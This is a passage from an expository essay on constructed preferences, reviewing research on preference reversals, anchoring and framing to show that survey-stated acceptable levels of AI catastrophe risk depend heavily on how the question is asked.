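# Constructed preferences and the instability of stated acceptable-risk levels

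## What does it mean to ask people how much risk is acceptable?

An acceptable-risk level is the highest probability of a stated harm that a person or public body says it would accept. Aviation and nuclear regulators have long worked with such levels, and survey researchers now ask the public for similar judgments about artificial intelligence. Since the late 1960s, psychologists have found that people often form a preference while answering a question about it, so the way they are asked partly determines their answer. Some advocates take the survey answers as the public's verdict on how dangerous AI may be allowed to become, and this finding is a reason to be cautious about doing so.

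Many AI surveys ask how probable a harm is, not how much risk is acceptable. One item in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) asks respondents for the likelihood "that in the next decade or two AI leads to human extinction", which they give on a slider from 0% to 100% that starts at 0. A respondent who answers 12% has given a risk estimate, a judgment of how probable the harm is, but has not said whether 12% is too much. Of two people who give that answer, one might accept that risk in return for faster medical research while the other sees it as grounds for a ban. To tell them apart, a survey has to ask what level of risk they would accept. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports an Australian survey that did this, in which half of the respondents would refuse even a 1% risk of catastrophe in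 exchange for a solution to climate change and 20 more years of life.

Public debate about AI relies mostly on risk estimates. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Evan Hubinger puts the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%, and that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance that AI causes extinction at 10% to 20%. A 2023 survey of AI researchers, used as a comparison in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), produced a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. These figures describe how likely people think catastrophe is, not how much risk they would accept. A researcher who puts the chance at 5% may be willing to accept no more than one in a million. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), named for the common shorthand for the probability of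 an AI catastrophe, examines the highest probability of doom that a benevolent planner would tolerate in return for faster economic growth. Finding that figure requires a view of what growth and survival are worth, which a forecast does not provide.

Risk managers routinely separate risk analysis, which estimates a risk, from risk evaluation, which compares the estimate with a threshold (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*). A threshold might state, for instance, that an AI system must not raise the likelihood of a given amount of criminal damage by more than a given number of percentage points. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026). AI developers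 mostly use capability thresholds, which name a level of performance that triggers safeguards but don't state the probability of harm. A survey figure could seem to supply that probability.

### Preferences and the ways of obtaining them

Elicitation is the procedure a researcher uses to obtain a preference or an estimate, including the wording, the units, the answer scale and the order of the questions. This procedure can vary a lot even when the underlying question is the same. The AI researchers in the 2023 survey typed in any number they liked. When the organisers of a Harvard event adapted the question for their audience, they offered ranges to tick and added a parenthetical about "unimpeded" development. The audience's median fell in the range from 40% to 60%. Since the attendees were self-selected, nobody can say how much of the difference between their answers and the researchers'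 came from the new format.

A stated preference is one that a person gives in answer to a question. Economists use stated preferences in contingent valuation, where people imagine a market for something like cleaner air and name the price they would pay. A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what people do or put up with. *The Economics of p(doom)* points out that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have mentioned risk estimates of about 10% to 25% in interviews and have continued to build AI. An observer could infer that they accept a risk of that size. This inference is shaky because a developer who expects rivals to build the same systems anyway does not see himself as choosing between a 25% risk and none. Arguably, people accept a risk only as part of an option, and whether they accept that option depends on the alternatives.

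Theories of rational choice assume that a preference survives changes in how somebody asks about it. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, a review of the psychological research, divides this assumption into two requirements:

- Description invariance: equivalent descriptions of the same options yield the same preference. A person who accepts a 1% chance of catastrophe should also accept a 99% chance of avoiding it.
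- Procedure invariance: equivalent ways of eliciting a preference yield the same preference. A person who chooses one safety programme over another should also value it more highly when she fills in a figure.

The second requirement is that different ways of measuring preferences should rank the options in the same order. Weighing meets this requirement, since two stones rank the same whether they are placed on opposite pans of a balance or weighed one at a time on a sliding scale. Preferences often do not. In an experiment that Slovic describes, respondents compared two highway safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When asked simply to choose, 67% picked the programme that saved more lives. Other groups saw the same problem with one of the four numbers missing and filled in the value that would make the programmes equally attractive. The experimenters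 used those values to infer which programme each respondent would have chosen, and only 4% of the inferred choices were for the one that saved more lives. The preference reversal, Slovic's main subject, is a similar discrepancy.

### From survey answers to policy

The case for letting stated acceptable-risk levels settle policy has four steps. They are numbered here as premises, although the last of them is also the conclusion:

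1. How much risk to accept is a value judgment.
2. Lay people are competent to make value judgments.
3. Survey answers report the judgments that lay people have made.
4. So policy should treat the answers as authoritative.

People who write about risk limits widely accept Premise 1. An engineer can estimate the chance that a system will cause a catastrophe, and an economist can estimate the gains from running it, but someone still has to weigh the gains against the risk. For this reason, Koessler and colleagues treat the choice of an acceptable risk level as a normative matter.

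Premise 2 assumes that technical training gives no special insight into what is worth risking. A parent can have a view on how much danger a cure for cancer would justify without knowing how a language model works. The idea already has some practical effect. Ziosi and colleagues report proposals to bring public input into thresholds for harms that are hard to quantify, for example through multistakeholder panels. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades AI companies' safety policies, gave one developer 0% on consultation, partly because it found no evidence that the company had asked the public what levels of risk are acceptable.

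Noetel comes close to making the whole argument when he compares the lowest expert estimate of catastrophic risk, 2%, with the risk Australians say they will tolerate, and then recommends mandatory safety testing and independent audits. He also cites the public's distrust of technology companies, so his case for regulation would still hold without the number. Premise 4 requires treating the public's answers as authoritative, not just giving them some influence. A minister who reads the survey but sets a limit on other grounds has consulted the public without meeting that requirement. This step also depends on the assumption, which advocates may leave unstated, that the people who would bear a risk are entitled to set its limit.

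Premise 3, unlike the others, is a factual claim about what happens when someone answers a survey, so research can show it to be false. Slovic opens his review with a comparison that Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler drew from baseball. One umpire says he calls pitches as he sees them, another says he calls them as they are, and a third says they are nothing until he calls them. Similarly, people might perceive their values with some error, know them directly, or construct them in the act of stating them. On the first two views, a judgment exists before the interview and the answer reports it. Tversky and Thaler thought the experimental evidence fitted the third view best, and Slovic agrees.

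A constructed preference is one that a person forms when asked, using the cues at hand, rather than retrieving it from memory. Slovic limits the claim to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, and someone who buys the same bread every week probably has a preference to report. Acceptable levels of AI catastrophe seem likely to be constructed, because respondents have no experience of trading such a risk against a benefit and few seem to think about it much. In a poll of 3,008 registered US voters presented in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), 27% called human extinction from AI likely, while 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. This is indirect evidence at best, since a voter can hold a firm view on an issue outside her top two.

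If respondents construct their acceptable-risk levels, premise 3 is doubtful, because they had no such level to report before they were asked. The premise may still be partly true. A respondent may already firmly believe that the risk of extinction must be tiny and construct only the figure. Her answer then reports a real belief, but one far less precise than "0.1%" suggests.

Premises 1 and 2 stand either way, since whether a limit on risk is a matter of value does not depend on how people come to hold values. Slovic's examples of choices in which people construct their preferences include careers, homes and surgical treatments, and few people would take such decisions away from those concerned. This weighs against calling a person unfit to judge because she names 1% under one wording and 0.01% under another. Slovic cites the philosopher Douglas MacLean, who considered informed consent in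 medicine and concluded that physicians need a more involved and interactive way of consulting patients, because they help to construct their patients' preferences whether they mean to or not. The patient still decides, but because her preferences may be constructed, her first reply to a particular wording cannot be taken as a judgment she had already reached.

### Constructed preferences and nonattitudes

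An older and bleaker explanation for unstable survey answers is that they are nonattitudes, answers given by people who have no opinion on the matter. The idea goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who used interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions about every two years over a four-year period. In *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (1964), he found that on a typical question only about 13 in 20 people took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected from coin tosses.

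Low stability might simply mean that many people had changed their minds. Converse's main evidence against this was a pattern in the correlations. If opinions drift, answers four years apart should resemble each other less than answers two years apart, and in his data they resembled each other about as much. He proposed a "black and white" model to explain it, in which some people hold a fixed opinion and everyone else answers at random. If *s* is the share with a fixed opinion and the rest toss a fair coin, the share taking the same side twice is

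*s* + (1 − *s*)/2

and the length of the interval does not matter. An agreement rate of 13 in 20 gives *s* = 0.3, so seven respondents in ten would be guessing.

The model fitted one question almost perfectly, on the roles of government and private business in fields such as housing and electric power. Converse estimated that under 20% of the electorate had a real opinion on this question, a group he called its "issue public". The model fitted other questions less well, which he attributed to a small group who had really changed their minds. He also considered whether badly written questions could explain the instability. People who had brought up a topic with concern elsewhere in their interviews gave much more stable answers to the standard questions on it, so the wording can hardly have been the only cause.

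*Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion* challenged his conclusion, using the panel interviews of 1956, 1958 and 1960 to reject the thesis that only 20% to 30% of Americans have true attitudes. Its objection is partly conceptual, that a person can have an attitude and still express it somewhat differently from one occasion to the next. This matters for acceptable-risk levels because people state them as numbers. Someone who says 0.1% in March and 0.5% in October may hold the same view both times, that the risk must be very small.

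A constructed preference differs from a nonattitude because it has causes that a researcher can find and manipulate. If many people receive the same cue, their answers should move in the same direction, and this should happen again in the next sample. Nonattitudes in Converse's sense have no direction. Two survey designs help distinguish them. In a panel, the same people answer the same question again after a long interval. In a split-wording test, randomly chosen groups answer equivalent versions of a question at the same time.

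| What respondents bring to the question | Panel, same wording | Split-wording test |
|---|---|---|
| A preference already formed | Answers mostly repeat | Groups give similar answers |
| No formed preference; they construct one from cues | Answers tend to repeat while the cues stay the same | Groups differ in a predictable direction |
| No opinion; they answer at random | Little more agreement than chance | No consistent difference |

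Neither design is enough alone. A panel with fixed wording can make a constructed preference look like a formed one, because respondents get the same cues at each interview, while random answers can look firm in a split-wording test. In 2023 the polling firm YouGov tried three ways of asking Americans about a pause in AI research, and support stayed between 58% and 61%, according to the research organisation Rethink Priorities. So changing the wording does not always change answers much, but these totals do not show whether the same individuals would have supported a pause a year later. Real samples will also contain a mixture of formed, constructed and random answers, and respondents with no opinion may be the most likely to rely on a cue.

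Whether answers are random or swayed by a cue affects how an analyst should summarise them. Suppose that nine in ten respondents name 1% as the acceptable risk and the tenth sets the slider at random between 0% and 100%. The random answers average 50%, so the overall mean is 5.9%, nearly six times what almost everybody said, while the median stays at about 1%. Using the median therefore greatly limits the effect of a minority of random answers, but it does not protect against a cue that moves most respondents in the same direction.

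## Do people have preferences ready to report, or do they form them when asked?

Psychologists first found, in studies of simple gambles, cues that move most people's answers in the same direction. Gambles suit this research because a short description contains everything people need to judge them.

### Preference reversals

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked students to compare pairs of bets like this one:

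- Safe bet: a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- Long shot: a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

The bets have almost the same expected value, which is the average result over many plays. For the safe bet it is (0.99 × $4) − (0.01 × $1) = $3.95, and for the long shot it is (0.33 × $16) − (0.67 × $2) = $3.94. A person could reasonably prefer either. But if she would rather play the safe bet, she should also want more money to give it up than to give up the long shot. In a preference reversal, she picks the safe bet but puts a higher price on the long shot.

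In the first of three experiments, 173 male undergraduates chose between the bets in each pair. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets again one at a time, imagined owning a ticket to play each one and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. They had picked the safe bet about half the time. In 83% of those cases they later asked more for the long shot, and 127 of the students did this for every pair in which they had picked the safe bet. The opposite inconsistency, picking the long shot and then asking more for the safe bet, occurred in only 6% of the cases where it could have. The students had also rated the strength of each preference when they chose, and their ratings were as strong for the choices they later contradicted as for the others, so indifference does not explain the result.

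Random error does not explain it either, as Lichtenstein and Slovic showed with a small model. Suppose a student truly prefers the safe bet with probability *p*, and that he reports the opposite of his true preference with probability *r* when choosing and *s* when pricing. Let *a* be the share of answers that favour the safe bet both times and *d* the share that favour the long shot both times. Let *b* be the share of reversals from the safe bet to the long shot and *c* the share in the other direction. The model then implies that

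*p*(1 − *p*) = (*ad* − *bc*) / [(*a* + *d*) − (*b* + *c*)]

whatever the two error rates are. In the first experiment *a* was 8.5%, *b* 42.5%, *c* 3.1% and *d* 45.9%, so the right-hand side comes to about 0.29. But *p*(1 − *p*) can never exceed 0.25, the value it takes when *p* is one half, so no combination of true preferences and random slips could have produced these answers. Slips would have caused reversals in both directions at similar rates.

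In the second experiment, students named the most they would pay to play each bet, and reversals became less common. People tend to ask more as sellers than they offer as buyers, and the gap was particularly wide for long shots. Sellers asked an average of $3.56 more than the expected value of these bets, while buyers offered 4 cents less. In the third experiment, 14 students played the bets for money on a roulette wheel. They went through all the choices and prices three times, and before each final answer the experimenter reminded them what they had said earlier. Even then, they reversed in more than half of the cases where they had picked the safe bet.

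Afterwards the experimenter interviewed the 11 students who had reversed and tried to talk them out of it. If gentler arguments failed, he described a "money pump". Suppose a student has priced the long shot at 700 points and the safe bet at 400, but would rather play the safe bet. The experimenter sells him the long shot for 700 points, lets him exchange it for the safe bet, and then buys the safe bet back for 400. The student has lost 300 points without playing either bet, and the experimenter can start again. Six students changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three only after hearing about the money pump. Two refused, insisting that their answers showed how they really felt about the bets.

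Students in a laboratory might not try very hard, so Lichtenstein and Slovic moved their experiment to the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1972), an early report of the study they published in 1973, describes a game that a professional dealer ran with a computer and a roulette wheel. The 44 people who finished it included a sheep rancher, an Air Force pilot and seven Las Vegas dealers. They reversed their preferences about as often as the students in the first experiment.

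| Experiment | Stakes | Picked the safe bet, priced the long shot higher | Picked the long shot, priced the safe bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 173 students, selling prices | Imaginary | 83% | 6% |
| 66 students, buying prices | Imaginary | 51% | 27% |
| 14 students, selling prices | Real | 56% | 11% |
| 44 casino players, selling prices | Real | 81% | 10% |

The casino game also included bets that players could expect to lose money on. These help rule out the explanation that players overpriced the long shots because they enjoyed gambling and did not want to sell. The price of a losing bet is what a player will pay to avoid it, so someone who enjoys gambling should pay little. Yet when players had picked the losing long shot over its partner, 76% of the time they then offered more to avoid the long shot than to avoid the partner. This figure is less reliable than the others because the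 researchers excluded about a third of the losing pairs, in which players had priced one bet as good and the other as bad. The stakes were also modest. Players could choose chips worth up to $5, but 32 of the 53 completed games used 5-cent chips and none used chips worth more than 25 cents.

These results threatened economists most, because their theories assume that a person's choices and prices come from the same preferences. David Grether and Charles Plott therefore ran the experiments in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), which they "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They listed 13 criticisms and possible artefacts, including the possibility that participants might behave oddly because psychologists were running the study. They paid participants according to their answers, let them say they were indifferent,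 controlled for the order of the tasks and had economists conduct the sessions. The reversals persisted, and participants with money at stake reversed more often than those without, although later theorists have questioned the measure used in that comparison.

Slovic recounts how other researchers tried harder to eliminate preference reversals. One team raised the payoffs and gave the two bets in a pair different expected values, so that an inconsistent participant had more to lose. In another study, the economist Robert Reilly put the money on the desk in front of the participant. He saw somewhat fewer reversals than Grether and Plott but conceded that the effect was persistent. Economists did not eliminate it until the 1990s, when they used experimental markets that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

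### Why prices and choices disagree

A reversal could mean that a person's preferences run in a circle, so that she prefers the safe bet to the long shot, the long shot to a sum of money, and that sum to the safe bet. Or her choices could be consistent with one another while her prices fail to match them. In 1990 Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman tested these possibilities by also offering a sum of cash between a participant's two prices. Suppose she prices the safe bet at $4 and the long shot at $7, and the sum is $5. If she would take the $5 instead of the long shot, she has overpriced the long shot, since she asked $7 for something she would swap for $5. Only 10% of the reversals were circular, while overpriced long shots accounted for nearly two-thirds of all reversals. "Overpriced" here means only that the price is too high relative to her choices, because the design cannot show that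 the choice is her true preference and the price a mistake.

The usual explanation for the overpricing is scale compatibility, the tendency to give an attribute more weight when it is in the same units as the answer. A person pricing a bet in dollars can start from the $16 she might win and work downwards. It is harder to turn a 33% chance into dollars, so she tends not to adjust far enough. The second of the 1971 experiments fits this account. Across its 49 pairs of bets, students were more likely to price the long shot above the safe bet when its prize was many times larger, but the size of the prize did not affect which bet they chose. Their choices depended on how much they could lose on each bet, which had no noticeable effect on their prices.

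If shared units cause the overpricing, reversals should become rarer when the prizes are not money. Slovic reports an experiment with prizes such as a week's pass to every cinema in town or dinner for two. The reversal rate fell from 41% to 24%. Reversals should also occur in choices without gambles. Offered $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years, 74% of participants chose the earlier payment. When they stated the smallest immediate sum they would accept in place of each, 75% put a higher value on the later one.

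A second mechanism, the prominence effect, affects choices rather than prices. People choosing between two options tend to favour the one that is better on the most important attribute, even if they give that attribute less weight when they fill in a number. In experiments from 1975, participants first adjusted pairs of options, such as two typists who differed in speed and accuracy, until they considered them equally good. When they later had to choose between the two, they tended to pick the one that was better on the attribute they cared about more. The effect would also explain why people favoured the highway programme that saved more lives when they chose, but not when they filled in a missing value. People look for a reason when they choose, and "it saves more lives" is easy to defend to themselves and others. To fill in a value, they have to decide how much money a life is worth, which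 is harder to do and to defend.

The effect also appears when no lives are at stake. In an experiment on environmental values, 41% of people chose cleaner air over a better computer but put a higher price on the computer. The researchers had predicted this reversal, reasoning that cleaner air offers a nobler reason for a choice, while a computer brings shop prices to mind.

Naming an acceptable percentage risk of catastrophe in a survey is a fill-in task, while voting in a referendum on whether to allow a technology is a choice. If the prominence effect carries over, and people regard survival as more important than the benefits of AI, they should look more cautious in the referendum than in the survey. The same voter could name a fairly high percentage in the survey and then vote for a ban, and an analyst would have no obvious reason to treat one answer rather than the other as her real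 view.

### Coherent arbitrariness

Preference reversals are contradictions between a person's answers, but Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec argue in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003) that even people who give orderly answers may have no preference to report. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories, with an average retail price of about $70. Each student first said whether they would buy each item for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then stated the most they would pay. A random draw decided which of the two answers would count for a real purchase, so students had a reason to take both seriously.

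The digits served as an anchor, a number that is present when a question is asked and shifts the answer towards it. Students in the top fifth of social security numbers offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 in the bottom fifth. For every product, students with above-median numbers offered at least 57% more than the rest. The digits plainly had nothing to do with the value of a keyboard. Although the students had no firm idea how much to offer, they agreed on how related products ranked. More than 95% valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and the wine described as better above the ordinary one.

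Ariely and colleagues suggest that a buyer starts with a range of acceptable prices. Suppose she would pay somewhere between $5 and $30 for an ordinary wine and between $10 and $50 for a rare one, and someone asks whether she would buy the ordinary wine for $25. Because that price falls inside her range, her preferences don't determine her answer, and something arbitrary may lead her to say yes. She then keeps her later answers consistent with that one. If the ordinary wine is worth at least $25 to her, for example, the rare one must be worth more.

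Ariely and colleagues tested whether mentioning a price would affect how much people asked for to repeat something they had just experienced. They played students a harsh 30-second noise through headphones, then asked one group whether they would listen to it again for 10 cents and another whether they would for 50 cents. A third group was not asked about a price. Over nine rounds, the students then stated the payment they would need to hear noises of different lengths. Those first asked about 50 cents wanted an average of about 60 cents, compared with 40 cents for those asked about 10 cents and 44 cents for the third group. The researchers concluded that the effect did not fade as students heard more of the noise.

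Later attempts to repeat these results have mostly found weaker effects. *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, 2012) reports very weak anchoring effects for ordinary goods and none for simple lotteries. Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the noise experiment and also found a more modest effect. According to a summary of their work by the Nottingham School of Economics, it is too early to demand a radical revision of economic models on this evidence. They argue that weaker replications are to be expected when journals rely on statistical significance alone to decide what to publish. For example, if one in ten surprising hypotheses is true, and researchers test them all with a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, more than a third of their significant results will be false.

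A weak replication can be uninformative too. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, divided the difference between the group averages in each noise experiment by the standard deviation, which gave an effect of 0.94 in the original and 0.26 in the replication. But the margin of error around the second figure was wide, partly because nearly half of the participants' valuations were 10 cents or less. It included effects as large as 0.64, which most psychologists would call substantial, so the replication's results were consistent with both no effect and a sizeable one.

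Anchoring of factual estimates has held up much better, and when researchers repeated the classic experiments in 36 samples, they found larger effects than the originals had. It seems that arbitrary numbers can move valuations, but that the size of the effect depends heavily on the task and is often much smaller than in 2003. People may resist an anchor if they remember what a keyboard costs or can work out what a lottery is worth. An acceptable probability of human extinction has no market price to remember, which is a reason to expect less resistance, though we can't confirm that from experiments on keyboards.

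If the theory is right, sensible survey answers are not enough to show that a respondent has well-formed preferences. Suppose she says she would accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for a cure for cancer, 0.1% for a cure for migraine and none for better video games. If her first number was arbitrary and she fitted the others around it, she could have given equally sensible answers with the first two figures ten times higher. To detect this, researchers have to vary the starting point between randomly chosen groups.

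### Discovered, inherent and calculated preferences

Research on preference reversals led Slovic to conclude that people form preferences when asked, a view Tversky and Thaler illustrate with an umpire who says pitches are nothing until he calls them. In Slovic's account, people may start from an anchor and adjust, rely on the most prominent attribute, or look for extra considerations that make one option easier to defend. Critics accept most of the experiments but disagree about what they imply.

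Plott had tried to discredit preference reversals, but his work helped to establish them. He later proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that people have consistent preferences but need practice, feedback and a reason to care before they discover them. Their first answers in an unfamiliar task are impulsive, and their answers become more consistent as they learn. The market experiments are the best evidence for this. Grether and Cox (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, compared people's decisions in markets and outside them while varying incentives, repetition and feedback. Slovic says that their market setting eliminated reversals, while Collins and James (2015) say only that it reduced them. In some experiments with repetition, the remaining reversals were about equally common in both directions, as they would be if people now had settled preferences and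 made occasional mistakes.

But a trader who loses money whenever her price contradicts her choice can stop the losses by changing either one, so she might become consistent without discovering what she prefers. If Plott's hypothesis is right, people who start from different cues should reach the same valuation after enough practice. The noise experiment tested this, and the researchers report that the groups did not converge, though the weak replications make that result weaker evidence against the hypothesis than it first appeared. Even if the hypothesis holds for markets, Plott's conditions cannot be met for the risk of extinction, because nobody can try a 1% chance of catastrophe several times and adjust.

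Itamar Simonson, who studies consumer choice, argued that researchers had focused too much on the effects of wording and context, and that people also have inherent preferences, which are dispositions to like or dislike things they have not yet come across. Someone who has never thought about a new kind of phone may still be disposed to love it, and using it then brings out a preference that she already had in some sense but could not have reported. Similarly, a person who has never thought about AI may be disposed to find almost any gamble with human survival repugnant, though that disposition would not give her a specific percentage for the risk she would accept.

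The disagreement is partly about the word "constructed", which has two meanings, as Warren, McGraw and Van Boven point out in *Values and preferences* (2011). It can mean that a preference changes with the context. They think all preferences are constructed in this sense, because context influences nearly every step of a choice, as when the weather affects a person's taste for soup. It can also mean that a person calculates the preference when she needs it. In this sense preferences are constructed to different degrees, depending on people's goals, their experience and the mental effort they can spare.

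A preference can be constructed in the second sense without being unstable. Hardly anyone remembers the product of 17 and 24, but people who work it out get 408 whether the question is written in words or figures. Similarly, a respondent who thinks through how many lives are at stake, what the benefits are worth and who would receive them might reach the same acceptable-risk level under several wordings, even if she had no level in mind beforehand. A constructed answer is unreliable when the calculation depends on incidental features of the question. The studies of gambles and prices show that this often happens when people answer quickly and have no established method.

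### How stable is a person's attitude to risk?

If people constructed their attitudes to risk from scratch each time, those who were cautious one year would be no more likely than others to be cautious the next. Psychologists have tested this by measuring the same people repeatedly. In a 2017 study by Renato Frey and colleagues, 1,507 adults completed 39 measures of risk-taking. Some measures asked people how willing they were to take risks, some asked how often they did risky things such as smoking, and the rest were tasks in which participants gambled for money. The researchers found a general tendency to take risks in the self-reports, and it was also related to what people said they did in daily life. When 109 of the participants came back after six months, their scores for this general tendency had changed little.

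This supports the view that people have some attitude to risk before they are asked about it. The gambling tasks, however, agreed only weakly with the self-reports. In 2025 Alexandra Bagaïni and colleagues published a much larger analysis combining data from many long-running panels. They too found that self-reports were more stable over time than behavioural tasks, although stability varied with people's age and the kind of risk. Different measures agreed so poorly with one another that the researchers doubted whether all of them captured the same thing. A person who calls herself cautious will probably do so again next year, but her answer is a poor guide to how she will bet in an experiment.

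Answers can also be stable in this sense while the numbers people give shift a lot. Researchers usually express stability as a correlation, which depends on how people's answers compare with each other and ignores their overall level. Suppose three respondents name acceptable risks of 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% under one wording, and each names a figure ten times higher under another. The correlation between the two sets of answers is a perfect 1 because every answer rose by the same factor, but a regulator using them to set a limit would get a figure ten times higher from the second wording.

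## How much do units, time spans and answer scales move the number?

An acceptable-risk level is incomplete without a period of time. Someone who would accept a 1% risk of catastrophe might mean 1% a year, 1% this century, or 1% on a single occasion such as the release of a new AI system. These are very different limits. If the probability of a catastrophe is *p* each year, and no year affects the next, the chance of getting through *T* years safely is (1 − *p*)^*T*, so the probability of at least one catastrophe is

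1 − (1 − *p*)^*T*

A risk of 1% a year comes to 53% over 75 years, roughly the time left until 2100. Conversely, a probability *P* over *T* years corresponds to an annual probability of 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*T*), so 5% over 75 years is about 1 in 1,460 a year.

| Risk over 75 years | Equivalent annual risk |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 109 |
| 10% | 1 in 712 |
| 5% | 1 in 1,460 |
| 1% | 1 in 7,460 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 75,000 |

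For small risks, dividing the total risk by the number of years is enough, but few people do even this during a survey. The table also assumes the risk is the same every year. AI might be far more dangerous in the few years when developers first build very capable systems than in the decades afterwards, and in that case no single annual figure would match the century figure. A respondent whose annual and century answers don't match may have this in mind, or she may have answered both questions with whatever small percentage seemed right.

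### Trips and lifetimes

Most American motorists in the 1970s did not wear seat belts, although they knew that belts worked. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, suggested that drivers were thinking about one trip at a time. By their estimate, 1 trip in 3.5 million ended in a fatal accident and 1 in 100,000 in a disabling injury. The average American made about 800 car trips a year, or 40,000 in 50 years of driving, which at those rates gives a 1% chance of a fatal accident and a 33% chance of at least one disabling injury.

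The three psychologists thought drivers ignored the risk because people can worry about only so many things, not simply because they were bad at arithmetic. People have to ignore most dangers to get on with their lives, so they tend to ignore those with a probability near zero. An earlier experiment supported this explanation. Participants in a farm management game could insure against five natural hazards, each for a premium of $500. The rarer hazards did more damage, so all five had the same expected loss. Only 33% of participants insured against a 0.2% chance of losing $247,500, enough to lose them the farm, while 73% insured against a 25% chance of losing $1,980. If people ignore a risk until its probability passes some threshold, describing it over a longer period could be enough to make them act.

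Slovic and colleagues tested this on seat belts with 79 people, mostly students, recruited through a university newspaper. One group read the probabilities of death and injury for a single trip, and the other read them for a lifetime of 40,000 trips. In the single-trip group, 10% expected to change how often they wore a belt, compared with 39% in the lifetime group. Support for a law requiring belts or air bags was 54% in the single-trip group and 78% in the lifetime group.

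A law of this kind is a judgment about how much risk is acceptable, so the result bears closely on acceptable-risk levels. However, it is weak evidence about the effect of time spans. With about 40 people in each group, the margin of error on the 24-point difference is around 20 points. In addition, the group given single-trip figures then read that belts were "just not necessary", while the group given lifetime figures read that they were "quite important". Some participants may have followed this advice and ignored the numbers.

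Bonner and Newell (2008), in *How to make a risk seem riskier*, varied the time span without adding any advice. They gave 48 Australian students the number of people who died from each of 11 causes, either per day or per year, and asked how great the risk was for the average Australian on a scale from 0 to 25. The students rated the other version a week later. Either result was plausible, because a death toll "every day" makes a threat seem close, but 36,500 cancer deaths a year is a much larger number than 100 a day. Students gave the yearly figures a higher average rating, 14.5 compared with 13.2 for the daily ones. The difference was small for cancer, at half a point, and largest for road accidents, which students rated 13.1 at 6 deaths a day and 16.4 at 2,200 a year. Eighteen of the 48 students, however, gave higher average ratings to the daily figures.

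### The same ratio in different numbers

Bonner and Newell's students probably reacted to the number of deaths and gave too little weight to the time period. People can make the same mistake with any ratio. Denominator neglect is the tendency to judge a ratio by its top number and overlook the bottom one. In one experiment, participants could win a dollar by drawing a red jelly bean from one of two bowls, and 61% preferred a bowl with 9 red beans in 100 to one with 1 in 10. They admitted this was irrational but felt they had a better chance with more red beans.

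In *When a 12.86% mortality is more dangerous than 24.14%*, Yamagishi (1997) found a similar pattern in judgments of danger. Participants rated the riskiness of 11 causes of death after reading how many people each one killed, out of either 100 or 10,000. They rated cancer as riskier when it "kills 1,286 out of 10,000 people" than when it "kills 24.14 out of 100 people", although the second rate is almost twice the first. The other ten causes and a second experiment produced similar results.

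But part of this effect may come from the layout of Yamagishi's questionnaire. Pighin, Savadori and colleagues (2011) point out in *The 1-in-X Effect on the Subjective Assessment of Medical Probabilities* that participants read the denominator only once, at the beginning of each session, and then saw a series of numerators. When they showed each person a single complete ratio instead, they found an effect in the opposite direction. They asked 63 women on an Italian maternity ward to imagine a trip to Kenya on which the risk of catching malaria was either "1 in 200" or "5 in 1000". On a seven-point scale, the women rated the probability at 3.8 on average in the first case and 3.1 in the second. Those given "1 in 200" were also more worried, whereas ignoring the denominators would have made "5 in 1000" more alarming.

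Pighin and colleagues then changed the numbers to find out what caused this. "1 in 12" still seemed larger than "10 in 120", so the number of digits was not the explanation. Ratings of "3 in 48" and "10 in 160" were almost the same, as were those of "2 in 5" and "40 in 100". The numerator of 1 therefore seems to make a risk look bigger. The last two comparisons also count against a general rule of denominator neglect, since the larger numerators did not raise people's ratings.

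People tend to judge a risk written as "1 in 12" to be larger than the same risk written as "10 in 120". This 1-in-X effect is real but modest. Sirota, Juanchich and colleagues (2014), in *Decisive Evidence on a Smaller-Than-You-Think Phenomenon*, ran five replications, and in three of them the difference was not statistically significant. They then pooled these with the earlier experiments, for a total of 11 comparisons and 1,131 participants, and found an average effect of 0.42 of a standard deviation. So if one random person reads "1 in 12" and another reads "10 in 120", the first will think the risk larger about 62% of the time. People who were good with numbers were just as susceptible as others.

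The evidence for denominator neglect is less clear. *Frequency or total number*, a study of how people read COVID-19 statistics, found only qualified support for it. Participants noticed no difference between ratios with broadly similar denominators, such as 100 and 1,000, and reacted only when the denominators were much further apart. Survey designers have no simple rule for correcting for the choice of ratio, because changing "1 in 100" to "10 in 1,000" makes the numerator larger but also drops the "1 in X" format.

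### The scale on which people answer

Participants in these experiments read a probability and said how large it seemed. Respondents to surveys about catastrophic risk usually have to produce the probability themselves, and their answers then differ much more between formats.

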